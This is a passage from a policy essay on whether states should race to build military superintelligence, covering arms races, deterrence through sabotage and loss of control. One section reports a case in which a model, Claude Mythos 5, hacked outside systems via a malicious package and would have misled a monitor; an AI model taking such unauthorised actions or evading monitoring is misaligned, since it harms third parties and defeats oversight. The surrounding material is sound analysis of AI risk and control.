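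Critics also worry that nobody would be held responsible for a machine's crimes. A court can punish a soldier for murder partly because he meant to kill, but a machine has no guilty intent in the legal sense. *Warfare* suggests that the person who switched it on might be responsible. That works for a gun that fires at anything crossing a line, because the operator knows what it will do, but less well for a superintelligence whose plans its operator can't predict.

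Machine errors could also do harm on a larger scale than human ones. One panicking soldier endangers the people around him, but if 10,000 drones ran the same program, a fault or a hack could cause them all to make the same mistake at once. Testing could find some of these faults before a war. Arkin's case is strongest for a limited task, such as guarding a ship against missiles, where engineers can test the machine thoroughly and few civilians are nearby.

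### Ending a war quickly

An overwhelming lead could save lives by shortening a war or making the enemy give up before the fighting starts. Robert Marks, an electrical engineer, defends a general form of this idea in *The Case for Killer Robots* (2020). He argues that advanced weapons make aggressors hesitate, and that a side that falls behind in technology will either lose or prolong the war, causing more suffering. His main example is the atomic bomb. He puts the dead at about 146,000 in Hiroshima and 80,000 in Nagasaki, and compares them with the historian Philip Jenkins's estimate that about ten million people would have died without the bomb.

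The comparison depends on that estimate, and historians disagree about whether Japan would have surrendered soon anyway. If it would have, the bomb saved far fewer people. The example also shows a difficulty with making an enemy yield without fighting. The United States had kept the bomb secret, so Japan's leaders could not take it into account until it had destroyed a city. A state with a secret superintelligence would have to prove its lead to make a rival give in. It might do this harmlessly, say by taking control of an unarmed satellite, but the demonstration would also warn the rival to prepare.

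Marks himself doesn't think superintelligence is possible. He calls the quest for machines that surpass people "modern alchemy" and says that computer programs will never write smarter AI software. That second claim is much harder to believe now that AI writes most of the code at major AI companies. His argument supports better weapons in general, so anyone who uses it to support superintelligence has to add the claim that superintelligence can be built, which he denies.

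Hallion's example of a quick victory is NATO's bombing of Bosnian Serb forces from August 30 to September 14, 1995. About 69% of the weapons were precision-guided, and Hallion knew of no civilian losses. Croatian and Bosnian government troops were also putting pressure on the Serbs by taking territory in those months, but the bombing ended the threat to the areas NATO was protecting and helped bring about the peace agreement that ended a long war.

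Iraq and Afghanistan are counterexamples. Conetta argues that American forces relied on guided weapons more than ever before and brought down both governments quickly, but that humanitarian crisis and lasting chaos followed as a result. American casualty figures are consistent with this account, since deaths from hostile action in all theatres rose from 312 in 2003, the year Baghdad fell, to 847 in 2007. A supporter could answer that a superintelligence would plan the occupation as well as the invasion, and would foresee mistakes that people made in Iraq. It might, but improvements in bombs are not evidence that it could govern a defeated country well.

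### A singleton and the end of war

The most ambitious version of the argument is that superintelligence could end war. Bostrom uses "singleton" for a single decision-maker at the top of the world order that no rival can challenge, such as a world government or an AI. *The Singleton Paradox* (Zweibelson, 2023), published by the US Marine Corps' university press, considers what an AI singleton would mean for armed forces. States fight to get what they can't get by agreement. If a singleton could settle every dispute, and persuade or compel everyone to accept the result, states would have no reason to fight.

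Zweibelson's "singleton paradox" is that the same machine could bring permanent peace or a catastrophic war, and nobody can know in advance which. He imagines the United States, Israel and China all coming close to building one. The first singleton would probably try to stop the others, perhaps by persuasion or a nuclear strike. A country that expected this might attack before a rival finished its machine, starting the war that the machine was meant to prevent.

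He thinks nuclear deterrence might not restrain the two sides as it has in the past, because it depends partly on enemies sharing a human outlook, which a singleton might not have. He also considers an alliance to stop anyone from building a singleton, but calls it the most far-fetched of his scenarios, since AI is harder to detect than a nuclear weapons programme and states have rarely given up a powerful technology.

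The argument depends heavily on the risk of a war to stop the singleton. If ordinary wars would otherwise kill 200,000 people a year, a singleton that ended them would save 20 million lives over a century. But if a war to stop it would kill 500 million people, a 4% chance of that war would cancel the entire gain. These figures are invented, and a supporter could choose a longer period or assume that a nuclear war is likely anyway. Supporters still need to show that the risk is small, and a close race between nuclear powers would make that hard.

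The peace might also be one few people would choose. Zweibelson compares it to a zoo whose bars the inhabitants can't see. Everyone would be safe from war, but they would no longer govern themselves and might not realise it. He also points out that human extinction would end war. We can't distinguish these outcomes from a peace worth having by counting war deaths alone.

### Whose lives each mechanism would save

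The ways in which superintelligence might limit casualties affect a state's own soldiers, civilians and enemy soldiers differently:

| How it would save lives | Own soldiers | Civilians | Enemy soldiers | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines replace soldiers | Fewer deaths | More deaths if the enemy attacks cities instead | No direct benefit | Lower only if other groups' deaths don't rise as much |
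| Machines follow the laws of war | Little effect | Fewer deaths if the orders are lawful | Fewer deaths among the wounded and those who surrender | Probably somewhat lower |
| An overwhelming lead ends the war quickly | Fewer deaths | Fewer deaths if order survives the victory | Fewer deaths if they surrender early | Possibly much lower |
| A singleton ends war | No war deaths if it succeeds | No war deaths if it succeeds | No war deaths if it succeeds | Lowest if it succeeds, perhaps the highest in history if the attempt starts a war |

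Remote-controlled robots already keep some soldiers out of danger, and a machine could follow the laws of war without being smarter than every human, so neither benefit is a strong reason to build a superintelligence. The humanitarian case for superintelligence therefore depends mostly on quick victory or a singleton, which would save lives only if rivals give in instead of fighting.

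## The case that rivals and the speed of war leave no choice

A government that doubts superintelligence would win wars quickly or save lives might still feel compelled to build it, because combat may become too fast for people to direct and a rival may hand control to machines first. Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, make both arguments in three essays from September 2024. They reluctantly conclude that the United States should lead in building empowered military AI. They argue that human judgement has biological limits, that requiring people to approve each action slows the machines down, and that Russia and China will build such systems anyway.

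Empowered military AI need not be superintelligent, but Hill and Gerras (2024) expect it to far surpass human intelligence. They write that next to an advanced AI, "Einstein and the village idiot will be indistinguishable". Their argument for fast machines sometimes becomes an argument for superintelligence, but the reasons for one don't always support the other.

### The limits of human judgement

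In *Meat Versus Machines*, the first essay, Gerras and Hill dispute the belief that intuition gives officers a lasting advantage over machines. They argue that nobody can test the claim that humans have special, spiritual access to the truth. They add that gut feelings evolved to help our ancestors survive and often mislead us about the modern world.

Expert intuition is harder to dismiss. The psychologist Gary Klein found that experienced firefighters size up a fire, recall a similar one and check whether the same approach would work again. They do this quickly and usually well. But when Paul Meehl compared psychologists' predictions with those of statistical methods, the methods did at least as well. Daniel Kahneman's explanation is that experts develop good intuition only in a predictable environment, with plenty of practice and prompt, clear feedback. War rarely offers any of these, and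 a bad decision may kill the person who would have learned from it.

A machine would face part of the same problem. Statistical methods need records of many similar cases, and there have been few major wars to learn from. Gerras and Hill answer that newer AI needs fewer examples and can survive its mistakes. It could also fight thousands of simulated battles, although these would be only as realistic as their designers' understanding of war allowed.

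Meehl's results also weaken the case for superintelligence, because the methods that matched the experts were often very crude. If a simple program can beat an officer at judging which radar signals are real, an army can use that program without building a machine that is better than the officer at everything.

Hill and Gerras would settle the matter by testing whether machines can beat the best human experts in simulations of complex battles. That is a sensible standard, but they would accept that the machines had failed only after what would probably be decades of work, costing hundreds of billions of dollars or even trillions. This makes their belief almost as hard to test as the spiritual one they reject.

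### People as a bottleneck

Officers might have better judgement than a machine but still be too slow to use that judgement. In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, Hill and Gerras recall a television comedy in which two workers can't wrap chocolates as fast as the conveyor belt delivers them. They hide the extras in their mouths and clothes, and the supervisor, seeing no unwrapped chocolates, speeds up the belt.

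Hill and Gerras expect something similar in military headquarters, where sensors and drones will require decisions faster than officers can make them, creating a backlog. Officers might then approve many strikes at once, accept the AI's recommendations without checking them, or change its settings so that fewer decisions reach them. The AI would then be making the choices, although a person would still officially be in charge.

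Critics draw their evidence from Lavender, an AI system that Israel has reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. One intelligence officer said 36,000 more targets were always waiting. A second officer spent 20 seconds on each target and felt he added nothing but "a stamp of approval". At that rate, reviewing 36,000 targets would take one officer 200 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take 6,000 hours, or ten days for 50 officers working 12-hour days. Some targets would move in the meantime, but Israel was not fighting an enemy whose machines reacted in milliseconds. Much of the hurry came from the length of the list and the pace commanders chose.

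People have less choice when a missile is seconds away. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (Zweibelson, 2023) describes how their role changes as weapons get faster. A person "in the loop" approves each action, while a person "on the loop" supervises and can step in. A defence system might combine the two, shooting at incoming rockets by itself but waiting for a human decision if it detects an aircraft. Against very fast missiles and large swarms of drones, Zweibelson expects people to end up "falling off the loop", trailing behind machines whose actions they can't follow.

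Machines can take over fast calculations without taking over the most important decisions. Zweibelson gives the example of SAGE, a computer network that the United States launched in 1958 to process warnings of Soviet bombers. People kept the final say over nuclear war. By the time the network was complete in 1963, Soviet missiles had made it obsolete.

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, thinks even human supervision would be too slow. In *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), he imagines thousands of swarms, each with thousands of drones, controlled by AI that reprograms itself during the battle. In this scenario, a side that paused to let a human intervene would lose. Commanders would have to write down their wishes beforehand, perhaps in tens of thousands of pages, and this document would be the last order they gave.

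Lacey makes one exception, arguing that people must decide whether to start a war, because false alarms have brought the world close to nuclear war before. But he also wants machines to be ready to respond to an attack without permission. If such a machine mistook a false alarm for an attack, it would start a war.

Lacey also thinks it would make little difference to military planners if AGI never arrived, because AI trained specifically for war would be enough. If he is right, the need for speed is no reason to build superintelligence.

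Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* objects that American doctrine still requires a commander to approve targets, after analysts have checked the intelligence and lawyers have reviewed it. This requirement settles who is responsible, but it doesn't guarantee the commander enough time to think. A better answer to Hill and Gerras is that armies can decide in advance which tasks need a machine's speed, such as shooting down a missile, and which usually don't, such as bombing a bridge.

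### Three motives for Russia and China

In *Beyond Belief*, their last essay, Hill and Gerras give three reasons Russia and China would push ahead with empowered military AI. Their working-age populations are shrinking, so machines could fill the gaps in their armies. Their leaders worry about coups, and machines would make them less dependent on soldiers. They also fear that the United States will get ahead.

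Shrinking populations are a reason to build many cheap robots, but a robot doesn't need superintelligence to replace a soldier who drives a truck or guards a border. Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026) describes another motive for adopting AI. Chinese military writers often treat it as a shortcut for an army with little combat experience. Superintelligence might help more with inexperience than with a shortage of soldiers, because it could work out lessons that Chinese officers haven't had the chance to learn.

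Rulers who fear coups have a reason to avoid superintelligence. A dictator might like drones that obey only the central government, but a machine that can outthink his whole government could be more dangerous to him than any general. He would want one only if he trusted his engineers to keep it obedient.

Fear of the United States could lead a rival to build superintelligence, but how strong that fear is depends on what the United States does. If each country builds it because the other might, both can claim they had no choice. Game theorists analyse this kind of trap with payoff tables.

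Hill and Gerras doubt that arms control could stop the development of these weapons. They argue that moral objections have rarely prevented people from developing terrible weapons, and that governments do better at controlling a weapon once both sides have it. They want the United States to work with allies and adversaries to keep AI weapons without safety controls from spreading. But they write that "there is no seat at the arms control table without arms," and think the United States can lead that effort only if it is strong itself.

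The history of arms control is mixed. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear missiles only after each had built more than a thousand. But Ireland, which has never had nuclear weapons, made the proposal that led to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and most of the countries that joined it had none either.

Waiting until both sides have a weapon also assumes that the second side will get the chance to build one. If the first superintelligence would be decisive, as Aschenbrenner argues, the loser would have nothing to bargain with. If he is wrong, states have less reason to hurry. Hill and Gerras's approach therefore suits drone swarms, which a rival can match, better than it suits superintelligence.

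### Winning the race and surviving it

In 2023 Zweibelson thought AI that could match people at every task was decades away, if it was possible at all. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, expects superintelligence, which he calls "AGI", within about ten years, and considers 2027 to 2030 the most crucial period. He argues that rivals could never catch up with the state that won the race, and he fears that an authoritarian winner would use its power to destroy all opposition. He concludes that the democracies, which he calls the "Free World", have to win.

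The state that builds superintelligence first also has to survive it, because a superintelligence, unlike a nuclear bomb, could change its purpose and turn on its makers, perhaps without their noticing. Zweibelson wants democracies to guard their AI secrets and deny advanced chips to China and Russia. Like Aschenbrenner, he thinks a lead of one or two years could leave enough time to reduce the risks, whereas three to six months might not. He discusses using weaker, trusted AI to watch over stronger AI, but warns that the stronger AI might win over the weaker one.

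A lead over rivals improves safety only if the leader uses it to slow down, and a government that thinks second place means destruction will find it hard to do so while a rival is catching up. Zweibelson warns that fear of a Chinese victory could drive democracies to take risks they would otherwise avoid, and that a reckless race could destroy humanity just as quickly as losing to a hostile regime.

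*Singularity Race* (Hopkins, 2022), an American army officer's thesis, suggests that a rival's superintelligence could be the next military revolution, after changes such as the industrial revolution and nuclear weapons. Hopkins says the first states to adopt such a change gain an advantage, but it may last only until others copy them. He recommends that the Defense Department include the threat in its strategic planning, which it could do without building a superintelligence.

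### What the United States and China say they are doing

The published military plans of both countries focus mainly on spreading AI through their forces quickly. In its January 2026 strategy, the Department of War calls military AI a race in which "speed wins". Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, wants the newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. He also orders the creation of a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. One project, Agent Network, would develop AI agents to help with everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Another, Open Arsenal, is meant to turn intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years.

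The strategy never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It does refer to classified annexes, so it can't rule out a secret programme.

Hegseth also tells the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means making a system pursue the goals its makers intend. According to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, the Navy has since adopted the same trade-off in a strategy under which language models would run aboard warships even when communications fail.

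That trade-off can make sense for a tool that people can check. The Decoder reports that one Navy AI program cut a submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes, and officers can still correct a plan before anyone uses it. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might be impossible to correct, so the same trade-off would be far more dangerous.

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), call their goal "intelligentized" warfare, which relies on AI, unmanned weapons and information networks. Janes reports that China's national plan for 2026 to 2030 makes this kind of warfare a priority. According to The Decoder, Georgetown University researchers who studied the PLA's procurement requests found that the PLA was testing AI for unmanned combat vehicles, cyber defence, ship tracking and finding targets. Nouwens (2025) cautions in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military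 Affairs* that nobody can accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces.

Chinese writers also cite American progress as a reason to hurry. Liu reports in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* that in April 2026 the Chinese army's newspaper, PLA Daily, pointed to the use of AI in the American and Israeli campaign against Iran and urged the PLA to speed up. This supports Hill and Gerras's claim that fear of the United States drives China's military AI, but it doesn't show that China is building superintelligence.

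In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), published in PLA Daily, two scholars at China's National Defense University argue that AGI would transform war mainly by speeding up science and technology. They worry that AGI would favour attackers so strongly that striking first would become the best defence. They also question whether people could control a more intelligent machine, and insist that AI stay under human control. But they want China to study AGI closely and to "guard against an adversary's AGI surprise strike".

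Hill and Gerras suggest that America's rivals may not share its fears about such machines, but Rong and Hu share many of them. Their views come from a single article, and its translator found no visible follow-up. Other Chinese military writing shows some of the same caution. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, reviewed more than 370 PLA Daily articles and found high hopes for AI alongside concerns about malfunctions, biased data and ethics.

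Experts disagree about whether China's government is pursuing AGI, though most think it isn't, according to the translator of Rong and Hu's article. China's August 2025 AI plan sets targets for AI adoption of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The Chinese phrase for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", so foreign readers may think a plan for useful software is a plan to build AGI. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence of a state-led AGI effort, but he admitted that he couldn't see into China's defence sector.

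In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body, recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The recommendation wasn't binding, and it was for AGI, not superintelligence.

### From fast weapons to superintelligence

Even if rivals are certain to build fast military AI, they may not build superintelligence. A ship's defensive gun can track and shoot at a missile faster than any sailor, and it needs hardly any intelligence. An army that wants 10,000 drones to react within a second needs good sensors, reliable communications and fast programs. A very large AI model might be too slow.

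But armed forces could end up with superintelligence without planning to build it. In 2017 Patrick Sullivan, a US Army officer, predicted in War Room, the Army War College's online journal, that private companies would develop it first because governments couldn't match their scale. The War Department already relies on AI companies for its most capable models, and it has committed to using the newest model within 30 days of its release. If one of those companies released a superintelligence, the department might give it military work before anyone had decided that it should do such work. So the absence of an official plan is only weak evidence that no military superintelligence is coming.

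Matching a rival is also not always the best defence. A state could defend against drone swarms with interceptors, jammers and its own fast AI, none of which has to be superintelligent. If Zweibelson is right that nobody could catch up with whoever builds superintelligence first, matching a rival's would come too late. The state would have to build its own first or stop its rival from building one.

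Zweibelson thinks an agreement to stop might be enforceable. An AI project gives off no radiation, but other countries might be able to detect the large datacentres, advanced chips and rare specialists it needs. He doubts that authoritarian states would accept real limits, so an agreement would depend on catching cheating early.

Finishing first could also help the rival, which could steal the technology. In the fictional scenario that opens his article, China gets its superintelligence in 2027, a year after OpenAI announces a breakthrough, partly by stealing from American companies. If theft is China's quickest route, better security would protect the United States more than racing faster would. China might still get there without stealing, but it would probably take longer, leaving more time to negotiate.

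Sullivan worried most about a hostile AI that nobody controlled. He wanted the United States to prepare for one, and to control how people used AI as far as it could. A second superintelligence would help against such an AI only if its owners could control it, and in Zweibelson's scenario they can't. In 2030 the American superintelligence takes over the country's defences, the Chinese one attacks within 12 hours, and the two destroy each other along with nearly all modern technology.

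## The case that racing to build it defeats its own purpose

Some researchers think a real race could end as badly as Zweibelson's fictional war between two superintelligences. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a state racing for its security would lose it. They accept the racers' own assumptions that superintelligence would give its first builder a decisive military advantage, that states care above all about survival, and that governments understand what is at stake. If these assumptions hold, a race would risk war between great powers, loss of control over the superintelligence, and the end of liberal democracy in the country that won. If superintelligence would not be decisive, a state could safely finish second and would not need to race.

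### War, loss of control and the end of checks and balances

Zweibelson also warns that war could come before anyone finishes a superintelligence. China and Russia would have to stop an American project early if it seemed likely to neutralise their nuclear deterrents, because they couldn't stop it later. An all-out nuclear attack would be suicidal, but Katzke and Futerman think a rival might risk a limited attack on datacentres and chip factories. It might use hackers, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, and hope that the United States would respond with restraint.

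They consider three ways to race without this danger and reject them all. Rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no reason to. The United States might try to keep the project secret, but its size would make it hard to hide. Or rivals might hold off attacking because they expected to win, but that would require a race so close that nobody could stop for safety work without risking falling behind. Aschenbrenner's plan for a two-year lead with a six-month pause has this problem, since a lead long enough for the pause might also be long enough to provoke an attack.

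Better security wouldn't solve the problem either. If China couldn't keep pace by stealing American research, an attack would look more attractive.

Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that fell behind regularly went to war. Players in a war game risk nothing, so this is weak evidence about how governments would act. Hendrycks and colleagues note a real case: the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It never attacked, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. But that bomb was less threatening than a decisive superintelligence would be, because it did not leave the United States at China's mercy.

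A state that avoided war would still have to control the superintelligence it built. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate the chance that it would fail, but they argue that the chance is higher if the racers' assumptions are true. A system powerful enough to defeat every other army could also defeat its owner's. To get so far ahead of other countries' AI, it would probably have to improve very suddenly, which would leave engineers little time to check whether the methods that controlled one version still worked on the next. A race would also draw people and chips away from safety research.

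Even an obedient superintelligence could destroy the democracy that built it. The company, project leader or officials in charge would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman want such a machine to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' orders, as a good soldier refuses an illegal command. But deciding on those principles takes time and public debate, which the speed and secrecy of a race would make difficult.

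A state has to survive all three dangers to win. If, for illustration, it had an 80% chance of surviving each one, its chance of surviving all three would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

The argument is weaker against people who expect a large advantage but not a decisive one. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a "strategic monopoly", which would cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent, from "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state overpower its enemies in other ways but leave their deterrent intact. A government that expected subnuclear dominance would still have a reason to race, and its rivals would have less reason to attack first. Katzke and Futerman think other states could keep up if AI improved gradually. Even so, a country a few years behind could lose a war over an island before it caught up.

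### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

A dangerous race might still be unavoidable. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, though both would prefer joint restraint to a race. In a trust dilemma, each state likes joint restraint best but races if it expects the other to race. The tables use invented numbers to show what each outcome is worth to one state, with higher numbers better. The other state has the same payoffs.

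| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival refrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State refrains | Joint restraint: 3 | Restraint alone: 1 |
| State races | Racing alone: 4 | Both racing: 2 |

| Trust dilemma | Rival refrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State refrains | Joint restraint: 4 | Restraint alone: 1 |
| State races | Racing alone: 3 | Both racing: 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival refrains from racing. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that refrains scores 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* on average, and a state that races scores 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p*. Racing is one point better whatever the value of *p*, so a state would race even if it knew that its rival had stopped.

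In the trust dilemma, if *p* is the probability that the rival shows restraint, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Restraint is better when *p* is greater than one half, so a state only has to think its rival is more likely than not to show restraint, without being certain of it.

How confident a state must be that its rival will refrain depends on the payoffs. Suppose *L* is what the state loses by refraining alone instead of racing alongside its rival, and *G* is what it gains from joint restraint compared with racing alone. Restraint is better when *p*, the probability that the rival refrains, exceeds *L* / (*L* + *G*). In the trust dilemma table, *L* and *G* are both 1, so the threshold is one half. Katzke and Futerman use 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for both racing and 0 for restraint alone, which lowers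 the threshold to one ninth. They conclude that inspections could prevent a race even if they were far from perfect.

That conclusion depends on the scores in the trust dilemma table. If refraining alone meant national destruction and scored −10, *L* would be 12 and the threshold would be 12/13, or about 92%. A government that feared defeat that much might prefer joint restraint and still race because its inspectors were only 80% sure that the rival had stopped.

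Which table is right depends on what a state would do if it were sure its rival had stopped. *Global, selective, or both?*, an article on AI governance, treats AI-powered warfare as a prisoner's dilemma because each country has an incentive to follow any other that develops such weapons. But both tables include that incentive, so we can't use it to choose between them.

Evidence about the dangers of winning would be more useful. If engineers showed they could reliably control systems much smarter than themselves, and states could protect their datacentres from attack, racing alone would look better than joint restraint. Joint restraint would look better if control failed more often as models became more capable. Negotiations could also reveal what governments want. A state that preferred joint restraint should be willing to open its largest datacentres to inspectors if its rival did the same.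 Refusal would be weaker evidence, because the state might only be protecting other secrets.

Leaders act on what they believe, so a single overconfident government could start a race. If China were sure it could control its superintelligence and the United States wasn't, China would race and the United States would have to follow. Fear can also start a race. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build superintelligence. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5% would reverse that choice.

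### Deterrence by threatening sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues also expect states to attack a rival's bid for dominance, but they think the threat of attack could prevent the bid. States would have little reason to try to build a dominant AI if every attempt would end in sabotage. They call this deterrent Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

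A worried state would start by spying on the project. It might then pay or blackmail an employee to tamper with the training data, or have hackers quietly degrade the training so that the finished model performed poorly. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the datacentre's cooling system or a nearby power plant. Later steps would be bombing the datacentre and then threatening targets unrelated to AI.

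Protecting a project from all this would be hard. Hendrycks and colleagues write that datacentres above ground have no defence against hypersonic missiles. Building them deep underground could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars. A rival could also sabotage the site before it opened.

Under the proposal, states would make the threat of sabotage as safe as possible. They would tell each other which kinds of sabotage to expect and in what order, and would build large datacentres far from cities. Inspections would help them avoid attacking a datacentre that only ran consumer services. AI systems might do the inspecting and report only whether a project broke the rules, so that no human inspector learned its secrets. The standoff would last until states had better ways to check on each other.

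In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Delaney estimates how likely this is to work with the United States leading and China threatening sabotage. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if they did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives an overall chance of about 25%.

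The same figures imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China would do serious damage and the United States would not back down. That outcome, which could lead to a major war, is about two-thirds as likely as success. The percentages are one analyst's guesses, but they show why it isn't enough to ask whether China would carry out its threat.

China would first have to detect the danger. Delaney notes that many influential people there doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, so China might follow American research closely and still miss its significance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) points out that security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let rival governments observe the work and interfere. Weak security would also make theft easier.

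The timing of an attack is difficult too. A nuclear launch is a single event, but AI can improve in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. China might notice very sudden progress too late, or prefer to copy the technology if progress were slow. Delaney expects progress over months or years, which would leave time to respond. He also argues that a vague threat can deter, since Russia probably violates NATO airspace less than it would if it knew nobody would shoot. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that sabotage deters only if key decision-makers already believe in the threat, and that advances in hardware and algorithms would probably make any such standoff temporary.

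Escalation may be the most serious problem. The economy and the armed forces both depend on AI datacentres, so an attack meant to stop one project could look like the start of a wider war. Delaney expects China to begin with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, leaving time to negotiate. But covert sabotage makes a poor warning, because the victim might mistake it for bad luck and carry on. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it useful that training runs are unpredictable, because this hides the saboteur's work, but the same unpredictability might lead a state to retaliate for an ordinary failure.

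### Whether the builder would keep control

The physicist Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, rejects the assumption that the winner of the race would control its superintelligence, predicting that AGI "will absorb and seek power rather than grant it". He proposes limiting how much computing power anyone can use to train and run AI, and building capable tools that do not combine autonomy, broad ability and superhuman intelligence.

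An AI system could seek power without being hostile to anyone. Developers train modern systems by rewarding good performance, and a system may learn a goal slightly different from the one they intended. Money, computers and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, so a sufficiently capable system might try to get them even though nobody told it to.

Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call it the default outcome if someone builds superintelligence soon. Hendrycks and colleagues think it "highly likely" if AI takes over AI research at full speed, partly because nobody could safely rehearse the later stages. They compare the risk with one from the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more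 than a three-in-a-million chance of that. If officials afraid of falling behind accepted a 10% chance of losing control, the risk would be more than 30,000 times as large.

Existing models can do harm while trying to complete a task. Anthropic's September 2026 report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* examines four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into other organisations' computers during tests of their hacking ability. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models online.

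Anthropic was most worried about Claude Mythos 5. The model used a disposable email address to register with PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. It kept writing in its reasoning that the internet was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with clearer evidence, the model usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

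The incident is evidence that a model can cause harm without goals of its own. Anthropic found no sign that the models pursued other goals, worked together or hid what they had done. But its pre-release tests had not revealed the problem. Anthropic also found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning would have led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. Zweibelson hopes that weaker AI could watch over stronger AI, but the weaker AI could be misled in the same way.

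The report is not evidence that stronger systems would try to seize power. The testers had asked the models to hack and had removed their usual safeguards. Newer models also took severely harmful actions less often in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, about 30% of the time compared with 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because, before doing harm, the newer models said they were in a simulation, which this time was true.

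Better isolation would have prevented the four incidents, but a faulty setup can't explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that British government testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, and it took unauthorised actions there too.

Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use, when nobody asks them to attack anything. This is less reassuring for military AI, whose operators might ask it to attack. An AI that mistook a foreign power grid for part of an exercise could start a war while trying to follow its orders. A superintelligence could do more damage before anyone corrected the mistake.

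### The racers' replies

Supporters of racing answer that rivals could easily break a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues agree, and call a treaty that cannot be verified "toothless". Armed forces want the dangerous abilities it would ban, and each side would suspect the other of continuing to develop them in secret.

Katzke and Futerman reply that superintelligence would be easier to bring under arms control than most weapons. They draw on research that found arms control often fails because inspections good enough to catch cheating also expose military secrets. This problem is smaller when the economy doesn't depend on the banned technology and inspectors can easily tell it from civilian products. A superintelligence project would need enormous datacentres, which satellites can see, and nobody depends on superintelligence yet. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips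 could provide further checks.

But companies also use enormous datacentres to train commercial models. Inspectors would have to distinguish that work from a step towards superintelligence, which they couldn't do from satellite photographs. A treaty might need to limit all very large training runs, which would make compliance easier to check but be more costly for the civilian economy. Katzke and Futerman concede that detection would become harder if developers could split training among many sites or needed far fewer chips.

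Governments could prepare to halt AI development without agreeing to halt it now. Barnett and Scher propose an "off switch", the technology, laws and institutions needed to monitor and halt dangerous AI development around the world. They want a halt to follow, possibly one lasting decades, but a government that disagreed could still support having the switch.

Advocates of racing also argue that a lead gives a country time to work on safety, and that it can use this time without its rival's consent, which a treaty would require. But time helps with only part of the task. According to Barnett and Scher, an American national project would also have to stay ahead, keep the technology from terrorists, avoid war and prevent a power grab at home. An extra year of safety research might make the machine easier to control, but it would also give a frightened rival another year to attack.

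Some of the companies in the race now favour slowing down together. Anthropic, whose chief executive wants democracies to have military superiority, supports "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development". The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and others.

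China would also have to benefit from a slowdown. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing won't accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. A simple freeze would have this problem if it preserved an American lead. Salib also argues that Washington should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that wouldn't require the two countries to trust each other. This proposal fits the trust dilemma, despite the dilemma's name, because a state can be confident that its rival has stopped without believing in the rival's goodwill.

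### A peace treaty covering superintelligence

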